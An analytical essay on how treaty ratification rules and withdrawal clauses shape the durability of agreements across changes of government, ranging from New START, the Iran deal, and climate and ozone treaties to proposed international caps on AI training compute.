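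Trump called New START a bad deal but did not withdraw from it in his first term. Bob Corker, one of the 13 Republicans who had voted for it, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee by then, and American military leaders valued the inspections. Trump also had little need to withdraw, because the treaty would expire in February 2021 unless both presidents agreed to extend it. For most of 2020 his administration refused a simple extension because it wanted a broader deal that included China.

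Biden took office 16 days before New START was due to expire. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, and because the Senate had approved that clause in 2010, he did not need another vote. Putin needed his parliament's consent, and both chambers gave it in less than a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*. The two governments completed the extension on 3 February. If it had required the Senate's consent, Biden would have needed 17 Republican votes in an evenly divided chamber, and only two of the 13 Republicans who had supported the treaty in 2010 were still there. The power to extend without a vote probably saved the treaty, but only because a president who supported it took office before it expired.

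Russia did the next serious damage to New START, without a change of government. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, although it had no provision for suspension. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits but stopped sharing data on its forces, and the United States soon stopped sharing its own. The treaty remained legally in force for its last three years, but neither side could inspect the other's weapons.

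### After New START expired

In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to respect the limits for six months. They pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, either side could do more or less what it wanted.

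The two-thirds rule did not cause New START to end. The treaty's only permitted extension had run out, and a new treaty would have needed 67 Senate votes. But Trump could have accepted Putin's offer as a political commitment without Senate approval. Marco Rubio, his secretary of state, called instead for a new era of arms control that included China.

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no arms control talks and set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the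 result useful but insufficient. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement about disarmament in 2022, and the five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. In early December there were still no negotiations on a successor to New START. Whoever becomes president in 2029 will inherit a political commitment to hold talks, but no limit on weapons.

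### The Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade, and to accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Obama made the deal as a political commitment, without the Senate's consent. In March 2015, while negotiations were still under way, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

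Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, and no new technology had made the deal obsolete. He objected that some restrictions would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles, as critics had argued since 2015. Of the American exits described here, this one resulted most clearly from a successor's different opinion. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before exceeding them.

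The 2015 Iran nuclear deal might have lasted longer as a treaty, but a treaty would have needed 67 Senate votes. In September 2015, 42 Democratic senators used the filibuster to stop the Senate from rejecting the deal, which protected it only while Obama was in office. The realistic alternative was no deal, which would have meant going without the roughly three and a half years of strict limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

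It is also unclear how much a Senate vote would have restrained Trump. He announced his withdrawal from the Iran deal 16 months after taking office, and gave notice of leaving the INF Treaty after 24 months and Open Skies after 40. This order is consistent with Senate consent giving treaties some protection, but also with how strongly he had campaigned against each agreement. The two treaties required six months' notice, but he could start reimposing sanctions on Iran immediately. Companies had up to 180 days to wind down their business there.

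The missing guarantee mattered again when Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for an assurance that no later president would leave, and Biden could not give one. The talks also failed for other reasons, including disputes over sanctions and inspections. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) described the United States and Iran as being in a frozen war by November 2026, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. The two countries might have come into conflict even if Trump had not withdrawn, but his withdrawal made it very hard for a later president to offer the same commitment again.

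### Leaving the landmine convention

More than 160 states have joined the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines, but Russia has not. In 2025 five European members that border Russia voted to leave. They argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed the threat they faced and that mines would help defend their borders.

| Country | Parliamentary vote to leave | Date of vote | Exit took effect |
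|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66–14 | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107–0 | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81–1 | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157–18 | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413–15 | 25 June 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

None of these governments came to power promising to abandon the ban, and in most of these countries the main opposition parties supported leaving. Finland had joined in 2012 and destroyed more than a million mines to comply. In every country more than four fifths of the legislators voting yes or no chose to leave, so even a two-thirds requirement for exit under the mirror principle would not have kept any of them in.

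The withdrawal clause may have encouraged them to act early. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop states from abandoning the ban in wartime, when they would be most tempted to use mines. A state that expects a war therefore has a reason to leave while at peace. Ukraine, already at war, could not complete a withdrawal, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

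## Environmental treaties across changes of government

The United States has stayed in every ozone treaty it has joined, but it has left the Paris Agreement twice and is due to leave the 1992 climate convention in February 2027. Both sets of agreements began with a framework convention and added commitments later. No senator cast a recorded vote against either the climate convention or the Montreal Protocol, the main ozone treaty. The design of the agreements and their initial support in the Senate therefore do not explain why U.S. membership has been more stable in the ozone treaties.

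### An unopposed treaty

George H. W. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The Senate consented on 7 October, and Bush ratified the treaty six days later. This made the United States the first industrialised country to join, as Bush (1992) noted in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*.

The Senate voted on the treaty by division, in which supporters and then opponents stand to be counted. According to the transcript, the US Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the presiding officer announced that two thirds had voted in favour. The transcript contains no totals or names. It supports neither Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, which gives the result as 92 to 0, nor Just Security, which describes a voice vote with no opposition. Nobody spoke against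 the treaty, so the vote was probably unanimous, but most senators left no public record that they might later have felt bound to defend.

The senators who did speak supported the treaty for opposite reasons. Republicans such as Trent Lott and Larry Craig praised it because it set no binding limits on emissions. Democrats regretted this and hoped a stronger agreement would follow. Al Gore called for a protocol with binding commitments, and Joe Biden complained that the treaty "mandates only good intentions". Mitch McConnell, a Republican from the coal state of Kentucky, feared that a president might reinterpret the treaty to create binding targets. The chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee assured him that any such change would need the Senate's consent, and the committee put this in its report.

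### Byrd-Hagel and Kyoto

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating limits for industrialised countries and agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments. The Senate objected on 25 July 1997, voting 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It declared that the United States should not sign an agreement limiting its emissions unless developing countries also accepted scheduled limits in the same period. It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, according to the summary in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*.

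The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but a little over four months before the Kyoto meeting, it showed other governments what the Senate would accept. According to Schelling's theory, this should have strengthened the American negotiators. They still agreed to a protocol that required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below the 1990 level and set no limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

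The two-thirds rule probably made no difference to Kyoto's fate in the United States. After the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against the terms, a president could not have expected even a simple majority. Senators who disagreed widely about climate policy supported the resolution, including John Kerry, who wanted a strong climate agreement, and others who wanted none.

### Paris and the election calendar

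The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided both obstacles. Every country sets its own target, so developing countries make pledges too. Because the targets are not binding, Barack Obama could join without a new Senate vote, and he did so in September 2016. In 2015 McConnell, by then the majority leader, had warned other governments to be cautious about relying on American promises.

The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump was first elected president. Its three-year lock-in and one-year notice period affected his two withdrawals very differently.

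| | First exit | Second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in force for the United States | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump took office | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Lock-in ended | 4 November 2019 | 19 February 2024 |
| Notice given | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| Time from taking office to exit | 3 years 9 months | 1 year 1 week |

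Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017 but had to wait more than two years to give formal notice. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election. On his first day in office, Biden filed to rejoin, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, after an absence of 107 days.

The lock-in did not delay the second withdrawal. The three years run from the date the agreement enters into force for the country concerned, according to the clause quoted in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The lock-in that began with re-entry in 2021 therefore ended 11 months before Trump returned. Any president who rejoins at the start of a four-year term will leave a successor free to give notice of withdrawal at once. If Biden had waited until January 2024 to rejoin, Trump could not have left before January 2028, but the United States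 would have spent three more years outside the agreement. Schonhardt (2026), in *So long, Paris*, notes that the United States is the only country to have left twice.

Even the first lock-in preserved membership more than policy. The United States remained in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but in June 2017 he also said that it would stop carrying out its emissions pledge, its central promise under the agreement. American diplomats still helped to negotiate the agreement's detailed rules in 2018, so Biden could rejoin on terms that the United States had helped to write.

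### Notice to leave the convention

In his first term Trump stayed in the 1992 convention, and his officials took part constructively in its meetings, according to Just Security. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States to leave it, along with 65 other international bodies. His memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, which left some doubt about whether he meant to end the treaty obligation. A formal notice of withdrawal on 27 February removed that doubt. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. The United States is still a party, but no successor will be able to revoke the notice before then because the whole notice year falls within Trump's term.

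The United States had stopped acting as a member a year earlier. In 2025 it failed to submit a required emissions report and sent no delegation to the convention's meetings. It also stopped its contributions, which Carbon Brief puts at about 22 percent of the secretariat's core budget in a typical year. The 1992 vote preceded both of Trump's terms, so it cannot explain why he kept the convention in his first term and abandoned it in his second.

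Jean Su of the Center for Biological Diversity called the withdrawal illegal and said her group was considering its legal options, according to an AFP report carried by TerraDaily. No one appears to have sued over the withdrawal by early December 2026, perhaps because a plaintiff would have trouble establishing standing.

The withdrawal did become an issue in a different case. The Justice Department had sued New York over a state law that makes energy producers pay for their greenhouse gas emissions, arguing in part that the law interfered with American foreign policy. New York replied that leaving the convention weakened that argument, because the federal government no longer had a policy of addressing emissions that the state could obstruct. The department answered that withdrawal strengthened its case, E&E News' *DOJ* reported. A treaty can thus affect the balance between federal and state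 power even if it requires few emission cuts, and leaving it may help or hurt states.

### Waiting for an American return

The convention's annual conference, COP31, met in Antalya, Turkey, from 9 to 20 November 2026, but the US government did not attend. The day after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, a congressman announced that 19 members of Congress would attend, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). They and several governors promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility", as Volcovici (2026) reported in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*.

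Other participants welcomed the promise but showed little sign of relying on it. The Marshall Islands' environment minister said his country looked to the United States for leadership, but added that decisions by American states and cities could make a major difference. Observers interviewed for Eco-Business' *Democratic midterm wins may boost COP31 hopes* expected the elections to have little immediate effect and urged governments not to wait for Washington. *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) quotes the UN's climate chief as saying in January that the doors remained open for the United States to come back.

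The new Congress meets in January 2027, less than eight weeks before the United States' exit from the UN climate convention takes effect. Congress could vote to stay in, but Trump could veto the bill, and only the president can revoke the notice of withdrawal. A return is therefore unlikely before January 2029. If the Senate's 1992 consent still allows re-entry, which lawyers dispute, a new president who filed the papers on the first day of the term could return the country to the convention that April and to the Paris Agreement in May. The country could not then give notice of leaving the Paris Agreement until May 2032, eight months before the next presidential term begins.

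The convention has survived the American decision to leave, and no other country has announced that it will follow. Joanna Depledge, a researcher on climate negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that an American exit would have been a serious threat ten years earlier, but that renewable energy had since advanced too far for cooperation to collapse. Sue Biniaz, the former American negotiator, was more worried, because the United States had often brokered compromises that the remaining members would now have to reach without it.

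### How the ozone limits grew

During the 1992 debate, senators disagreed about whether the ozone treaties were a model for climate policy. McConnell saw no evidence that developing countries would follow an American lead on carbon dioxide as they had on ozone. Gore cited the Montreal Protocol as proof that American industry could meet binding deadlines.

The ozone treaties control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set up cooperation on research, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on the chemicals. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the protocol, and the Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0. Unlike the climate convention, the protocol contained a real obligation, since it required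 industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten it in two ways. They must amend the protocol to control a new chemical, and each country decides whether to ratify the amendment. They need only adopt an adjustment to speed up cuts in a chemical already on the list. If they cannot reach consensus, an adjustment can pass with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to turn the 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

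The Senate therefore consented once to a treaty that could become much stricter without another vote. On climate, by contrast, McConnell had secured an assurance that binding limits would have to come back to the Senate. An adjustment procedure allows a treaty to be updated as the science changes without 67 votes each time. But it also requires legislators to approve obligations before they know what those will be, and senators might refuse to do so where the possible costs are high.

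Congress then wrote the phase-out into domestic law through the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments set their own schedule for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed it up whenever the parties to the protocol sped up theirs. Where the statute and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce a decision by the parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, because the Senate had not consented to such decisions and Congress had not enacted them. The ruling did not affect the main limits, because they are part of the treaty and the statute.

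The most direct political attack came in 1995, after Republicans had won both chambers of Congress. Tom DeLay, a senior House Republican who had owned a pest-control business, introduced a bill to repeal the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act, and another Republican proposed delaying the end of CFC production. Neither bill passed. The phase-out was months away, and chemical companies had already invested in substitutes that would lose sales if CFCs stayed on the market. The protocol also restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so American producers would have lost customers abroad if the United States had left.

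### A statute before the treaty

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The protocol did not cover HFCs, so controlling them required an amendment, which the parties adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, a few weeks before Trump's first election. It requires most industrialised countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036.

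Trump's first administration neither rejected the Kigali Amendment nor sent it to the Senate. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use its ozone powers to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them, leaving a gap in federal policy. Several states began writing their own rules. American companies that had developed the next generation of refrigerants wanted a single national schedule, and they found sponsors in both parties for the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which cuts the supply of HFCs on nearly the same schedule as the amendment. Trump signed it in December 2020.

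The act's passage is weak evidence of how many legislators cared about HFCs, because congressional leaders put it into a spending and pandemic relief package thousands of pages long, which the Senate passed by 92 votes to 6. A treaty could not have passed that way, because the Senate votes on a resolution of ratification separately. Supporters of ordinary legislation can attach a modest measure to a bill that Congress badly needs to pass, an advantage that Hathaway's comparison of the 51st and 67th senators omits.

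When the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, American law already required the cuts in HFCs. Ratification added a promise to other countries and protection for exports, since from 2033 parties may not trade HFCs with countries that have not joined. Senators also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China, which has later deadlines under the protocol, is no longer a developing country. Even though ratification required no new cuts and industry supported it, the amendment received only five votes more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

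The statute caps HFC supply at 60 percent of the baseline in 2026 and at 30 percent from 2029. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected a claim that Congress had given the EPA too much freedom to divide the allowances among companies. That autumn the agency proposed to loosen or delay several of its rules about which HFCs new equipment may contain, including in supermarkets and cold stores, arguing that the rules raised costs. The proposal did not change the national cap, which only Congress can relax. If new equipment goes on using the older chemicals while the cap falls, the price of those chemicals will probably rise. Trump's January 2026 memorandum on international bodies did not include the ozone treaties.

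### Two governments that reversed course on Kyoto

Canada and Australia, both large exporters of fossil fuel, signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998. Both have parliamentary systems in which the government can ratify a treaty without a supermajority. In each country a new government reversed its predecessor's policy on Kyoto, one in favor of the protocol and the other against it.

Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in December 2002 after winning a vote in the House of Commons. It promised to cut emissions to an average of 6 percent below their 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Stephen Harper, who had called Kyoto a socialist scheme while in opposition, became prime minister in February 2006. His Conservative minority government dropped the target but did not withdraw from the protocol.

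Canada's opposition parties used their combined majority to pass the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in June 2007. It required the government to publish a plan each year for meeting the Kyoto target. The government published documents showing that it would miss the target, and an environmental group sued. In 2008 a federal court ruled that Parliament, not judges, should decide whether the plans were good enough. The law remained in force, but no one could effectively compel the government to comply.

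Canada had been free to withdraw from Kyoto since February 2008, but Harper's government gave notice only in December 2011, seven months after winning a majority. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said that meeting the target would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emission credits. Parliament repealed the act implementing Kyoto in June 2012. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former legislator, argued in court that the government had broken the act by withdrawing, but he lost. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the end of the period for meeting Canada's target.

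Australia's conservative government negotiated an unusually generous emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, 8 percent above the 1990 level, but in 2002 Prime Minister John Howard announced that he would not ratify the treaty. Labor won the November 2007 election on a promise to ratify it. The new prime minister, Kevin Rudd, signed the ratification papers on 3 December, the day he took office, and needed no vote in parliament. The protocol took effect for Australia the following March.

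The carbon price that Australia's Labor government introduced in 2012 became the main issue of the next election, and Tony Abbott's conservative government repealed it in July 2014. But Abbott kept Australia in the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2016 his conservative successor, Malcolm Turnbull, ratified the Paris Agreement and the amendment that extended Kyoto to 2020. Australia met its first Kyoto target comfortably, helped by a rule that let it count falling emissions from land clearing.

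### Votes, costs, companies and statutes

The table lists the size of the vote alongside the other likely explanations. The last column describes what happened after opponents of the commitment, or of similar regulation, gained power.

| Commitment | Vote at approval | Law requiring the cuts | Affected industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, United States | 83–0 | Clean Air Act, since 1990 | Largely in favour by 1988 | Still in force |
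| Kigali Amendment, United States | 69–27 | 2020 act | Largely in favour | Still in force |
| Climate convention, United States | No recorded opposition | None needed | Content without binding limits | Exit due February 2027 |
| Paris Agreement, United States | No Senate vote | No national cap | Divided | Two exits |
| Kyoto Protocol, Canada | Majority in the Commons | 2007 act, not enforceable in court | Oil producers opposed | Exit in 2012 |
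| Kyoto Protocol, Australia | None required | Carbon price, 2012–14 | Miners largely opposed | Kept |

The ratification vote explains little of this pattern. Australia ratified without a vote and stayed in, while the treaties the United States has left include one that no senator opposed. The Kigali Amendment has the narrowest Senate margin in the table, but the presidency has changed hands only once since its ratification, so its survival is weak evidence so far.

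Cost explains why Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and Australia stayed better than anything else in the table. Both countries later had governments that disliked climate regulation. For Canada, staying meant either paying billions or breaking an obligation, while an Australian government could repeal the main climate law and still meet its target. Costs also differed sharply between treaties for the United States. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared published estimates and found that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. For Kyoto, the estimates were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Estimates of climate damage have risen since then, but these were closer to what politicians believed when they made their decisions.

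Politicians often respond more to a treaty's cost to companies than to its cost to the country. A handful of firms made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, opposed controls until 1986, when it concluded that international limits were likely and that it could sell the replacements. Less than two weeks after the Senate approved the protocol, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Coal and oil companies had no comparable substitute to sell, so binding climate limits threatened their main business. Industry support for CFC limits was also partly a result of expected regulation. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when it expected no new limits, and expanded it again once limits seemed likely.

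Statutes have a mixed record of surviving changes of government. Canada's implementation act and Australia's carbon price each ended within about two years of a party that opposed them winning a majority. In the United States, Obama's plan to cut emissions from power stations was only a regulation, which the Supreme Court suspended in 2016 and Trump's EPA repealed in 2019. Biden's main climate law, a package of tax credits and spending, passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50 in 2022, and Congress cut much of it back in July 2025 after another 51 to 50 Senate vote. Both bills were budget measures, so neither needed the 60 Senate votes that repealing the HFC cap would normally take.

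It is hard to say how much that protection contributed to the cap's survival, because the industry also wanted the cap. The EPA's 2025 proposal offers some evidence that the protection mattered. The agency proposed to relax the equipment rules, which it had written itself and could rewrite, but left the cap unchanged, though the same administration oversaw both and thought that HFC regulation raised prices. Companies had also invested because of the equipment rules, but the agency proposed to weaken them anyway.

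## Ratifying limits on AI training runs

No government has accepted an international limit on how large an AI model its companies may train. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents. These agreements are political commitments, which a later American president could drop without a vote or written notice.

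### The US-China understandings of 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in September 2026, and afterwards both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The American record of the deal is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It does not define an incident, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it is unclear what each side would tell the other. The fact sheet also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

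Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

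Neither government has published a signed text for any of this. International law can treat a spoken promise as binding if the leader who made it meant to bind the state, but neither side has suggested that its leader meant to. A president who took office in January 2029 could end the dialogue by not sending anyone to it, and could end the channel by not answering. The president would not have to give notice or get agreement from Congress or China.

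The Trump administration seems to oppose global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

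In November 2024, two months before Biden's term ended, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls that statement helpful, and the Shenzhen understanding extends the idea to major military operations in general. The idea survived a change of president, probably because it required little of either country. A limit on training runs would cost companies money and might cause a country to lose its lead.

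### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Biden administration signed it on the first day, but the United States has not ratified it. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

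Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no limit on training runs and does not cover national defence. A party can leave at any time on roughly three months' notice. A protocol could in principle add binding limits, as the Montreal Protocol did for the Vienna Convention on ozone, but China has not signed the AI convention, so a cap on training runs would probably need a separate agreement.

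### Proposed compute caps

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute cap is an agreed limit on that number. Larger runs need thousands of specialised chips and tend to produce more capable models. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a finished model is.

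The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Some existing models had already passed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

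Under the same proposal, anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A council that began with the United States and China would run the agreement. The ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Finke lists some of the conditions that Scher and colleagues set for ending it, including expert agreement that methods for controlling such systems work, and strong controls on misuse.

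*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers could exceed a threshold for training compute if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks it found unacceptable. Earlier proposals reviewed in the paper set the threshold between 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and 10^25, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Domestic rules have been looser. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25, and an executive order that Biden signed in 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26.

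These numbers are easier to compare as running time on real hardware. The table assumes a facility with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of its rated speed. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Threshold | Source | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 4 minutes |
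| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI, EU AI Act | 1 month |
| 10^26 FLOP | Biden's executive order | 9½ months |

Finke concentrates on how a cap should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined but that some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the cap for two more or let it lapse. The ozone negotiators studied the problem before agreeing limits, but Finke would set the limits first because AI changes much faster.

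### A four-month exit

Finke would also let a member leave early, on four months' notice, if it cited extraordinary events. He bases the notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a data centre once it had enough chips for a run at the cap. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. If members had to wait much longer than four months to leave, the outsider could catch up while the cap still bound them. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

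A president who simply disliked the cap could also use a clause written for this emergency. One who took office on 20 January 2029 and gave notice that day would be free of the cap on 20 May, after four months. The Vienna Convention's default notice period for treaties without a withdrawal clause is twelve months. Requiring members to cite extraordinary events would add little protection if each member judged for itself whether such events had occurred, as in the nuclear treaties. Finke accepts part of this objection, rating such clauses high for preserving sovereignty but low for accuracy, meaning how closely withdrawal tracks real danger.

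He also suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That seems doubtful, because negotiators who had read his proposal would have foreseen the change.

Drafters could allow a member to leave on four months' notice only if inspectors confirmed that a non-member was building a facility capable of exceeding the cap. Otherwise, a member would have to wait out a three-year lock-in and then give a year's notice. If the cap took effect on 1 January 2028, a president elected that year could not leave without such confirmation before January 2032, a year before the cap was due to lapse.

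The five-year term also creates a risk that a new president will let the cap expire. Any five-year period includes at least one American inauguration, and two if it begins within the 12 months before one. A cap that began on 1 January 2028 would come up for extension 19 days before the end of the next presidential term, so the president who took office in 2029 could decline to extend it even if the agreement barred withdrawal.

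### Votes and domestic law

A treaty binds the United States, but private companies do most of the training. To enforce a cap, the government would need powers to license large runs, make owners declare their chips, inspect data centres and punish violations. American lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money by itself, so Congress would have to pass a statute. The House, and usually 60 senators, would have to agree even if the president used the Article II process. The statute can come long after the Senate consents to the treaty, as when Congress passed the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate's consent.

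| Route | Votes needed to join | Law binding companies | What a president could undo alone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 senators | A separate statute | Membership, after the notice period |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Usually 60 senators and a House majority | The same statute can do both | Membership, after the notice period |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Existing law only | Membership, after any notice period, and related orders |
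| Political commitment | None | Existing law only | Everything, at once |

The vote counts assume that all 100 senators vote. For the first two routes, Congress could also try to forbid withdrawal without its approval, as it did for NATO.

Neither party has close to 67 seats in the Senate elected in November 2026. Republicans held 53 before the election, which would leave a united party 14 votes short for a treaty and seven short for a statute facing a filibuster. A president's party with 50 seats would need 17 more votes for a treaty and 10 more for a statute, and one with 47 would need 20 and 13. Because a cap requires a statute in any case, the treaty route adds only seven votes to the 60 its supporters already need.

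For now, the president may be a larger obstacle than the Senate. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said in Shenzhen he would not allow strong regulations that aimed to control or suppress AI. Congress could override his veto of a statute but could not join an international agreement without him. If he changed his mind, he might find it easier to win ratification than a Democratic president would, since Democratic senators have tended to support arms control whoever proposes it. It is unknown whether they would see a limit on AI the same way.

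A president who wanted a cap could avoid Congress by making a sole executive agreement, but it would be weak. Federal law bars presidents from limiting American armaments this way, and that ban might apply if the cap covered military AI. Existing statutes also give the president only partial control over private training. Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports of large training runs. Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

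A statute is harder to remove than a president's commitment to an agreement. If Congress did not tie the statute to membership, it would still bind American companies after a president left the agreement. Those companies would then face limits that their Chinese competitors did not, and they would press Congress to repeal the law. Refrigerant makers wanted the national schedule Congress wrote for them, but AI developers might oppose a law limiting their training runs.

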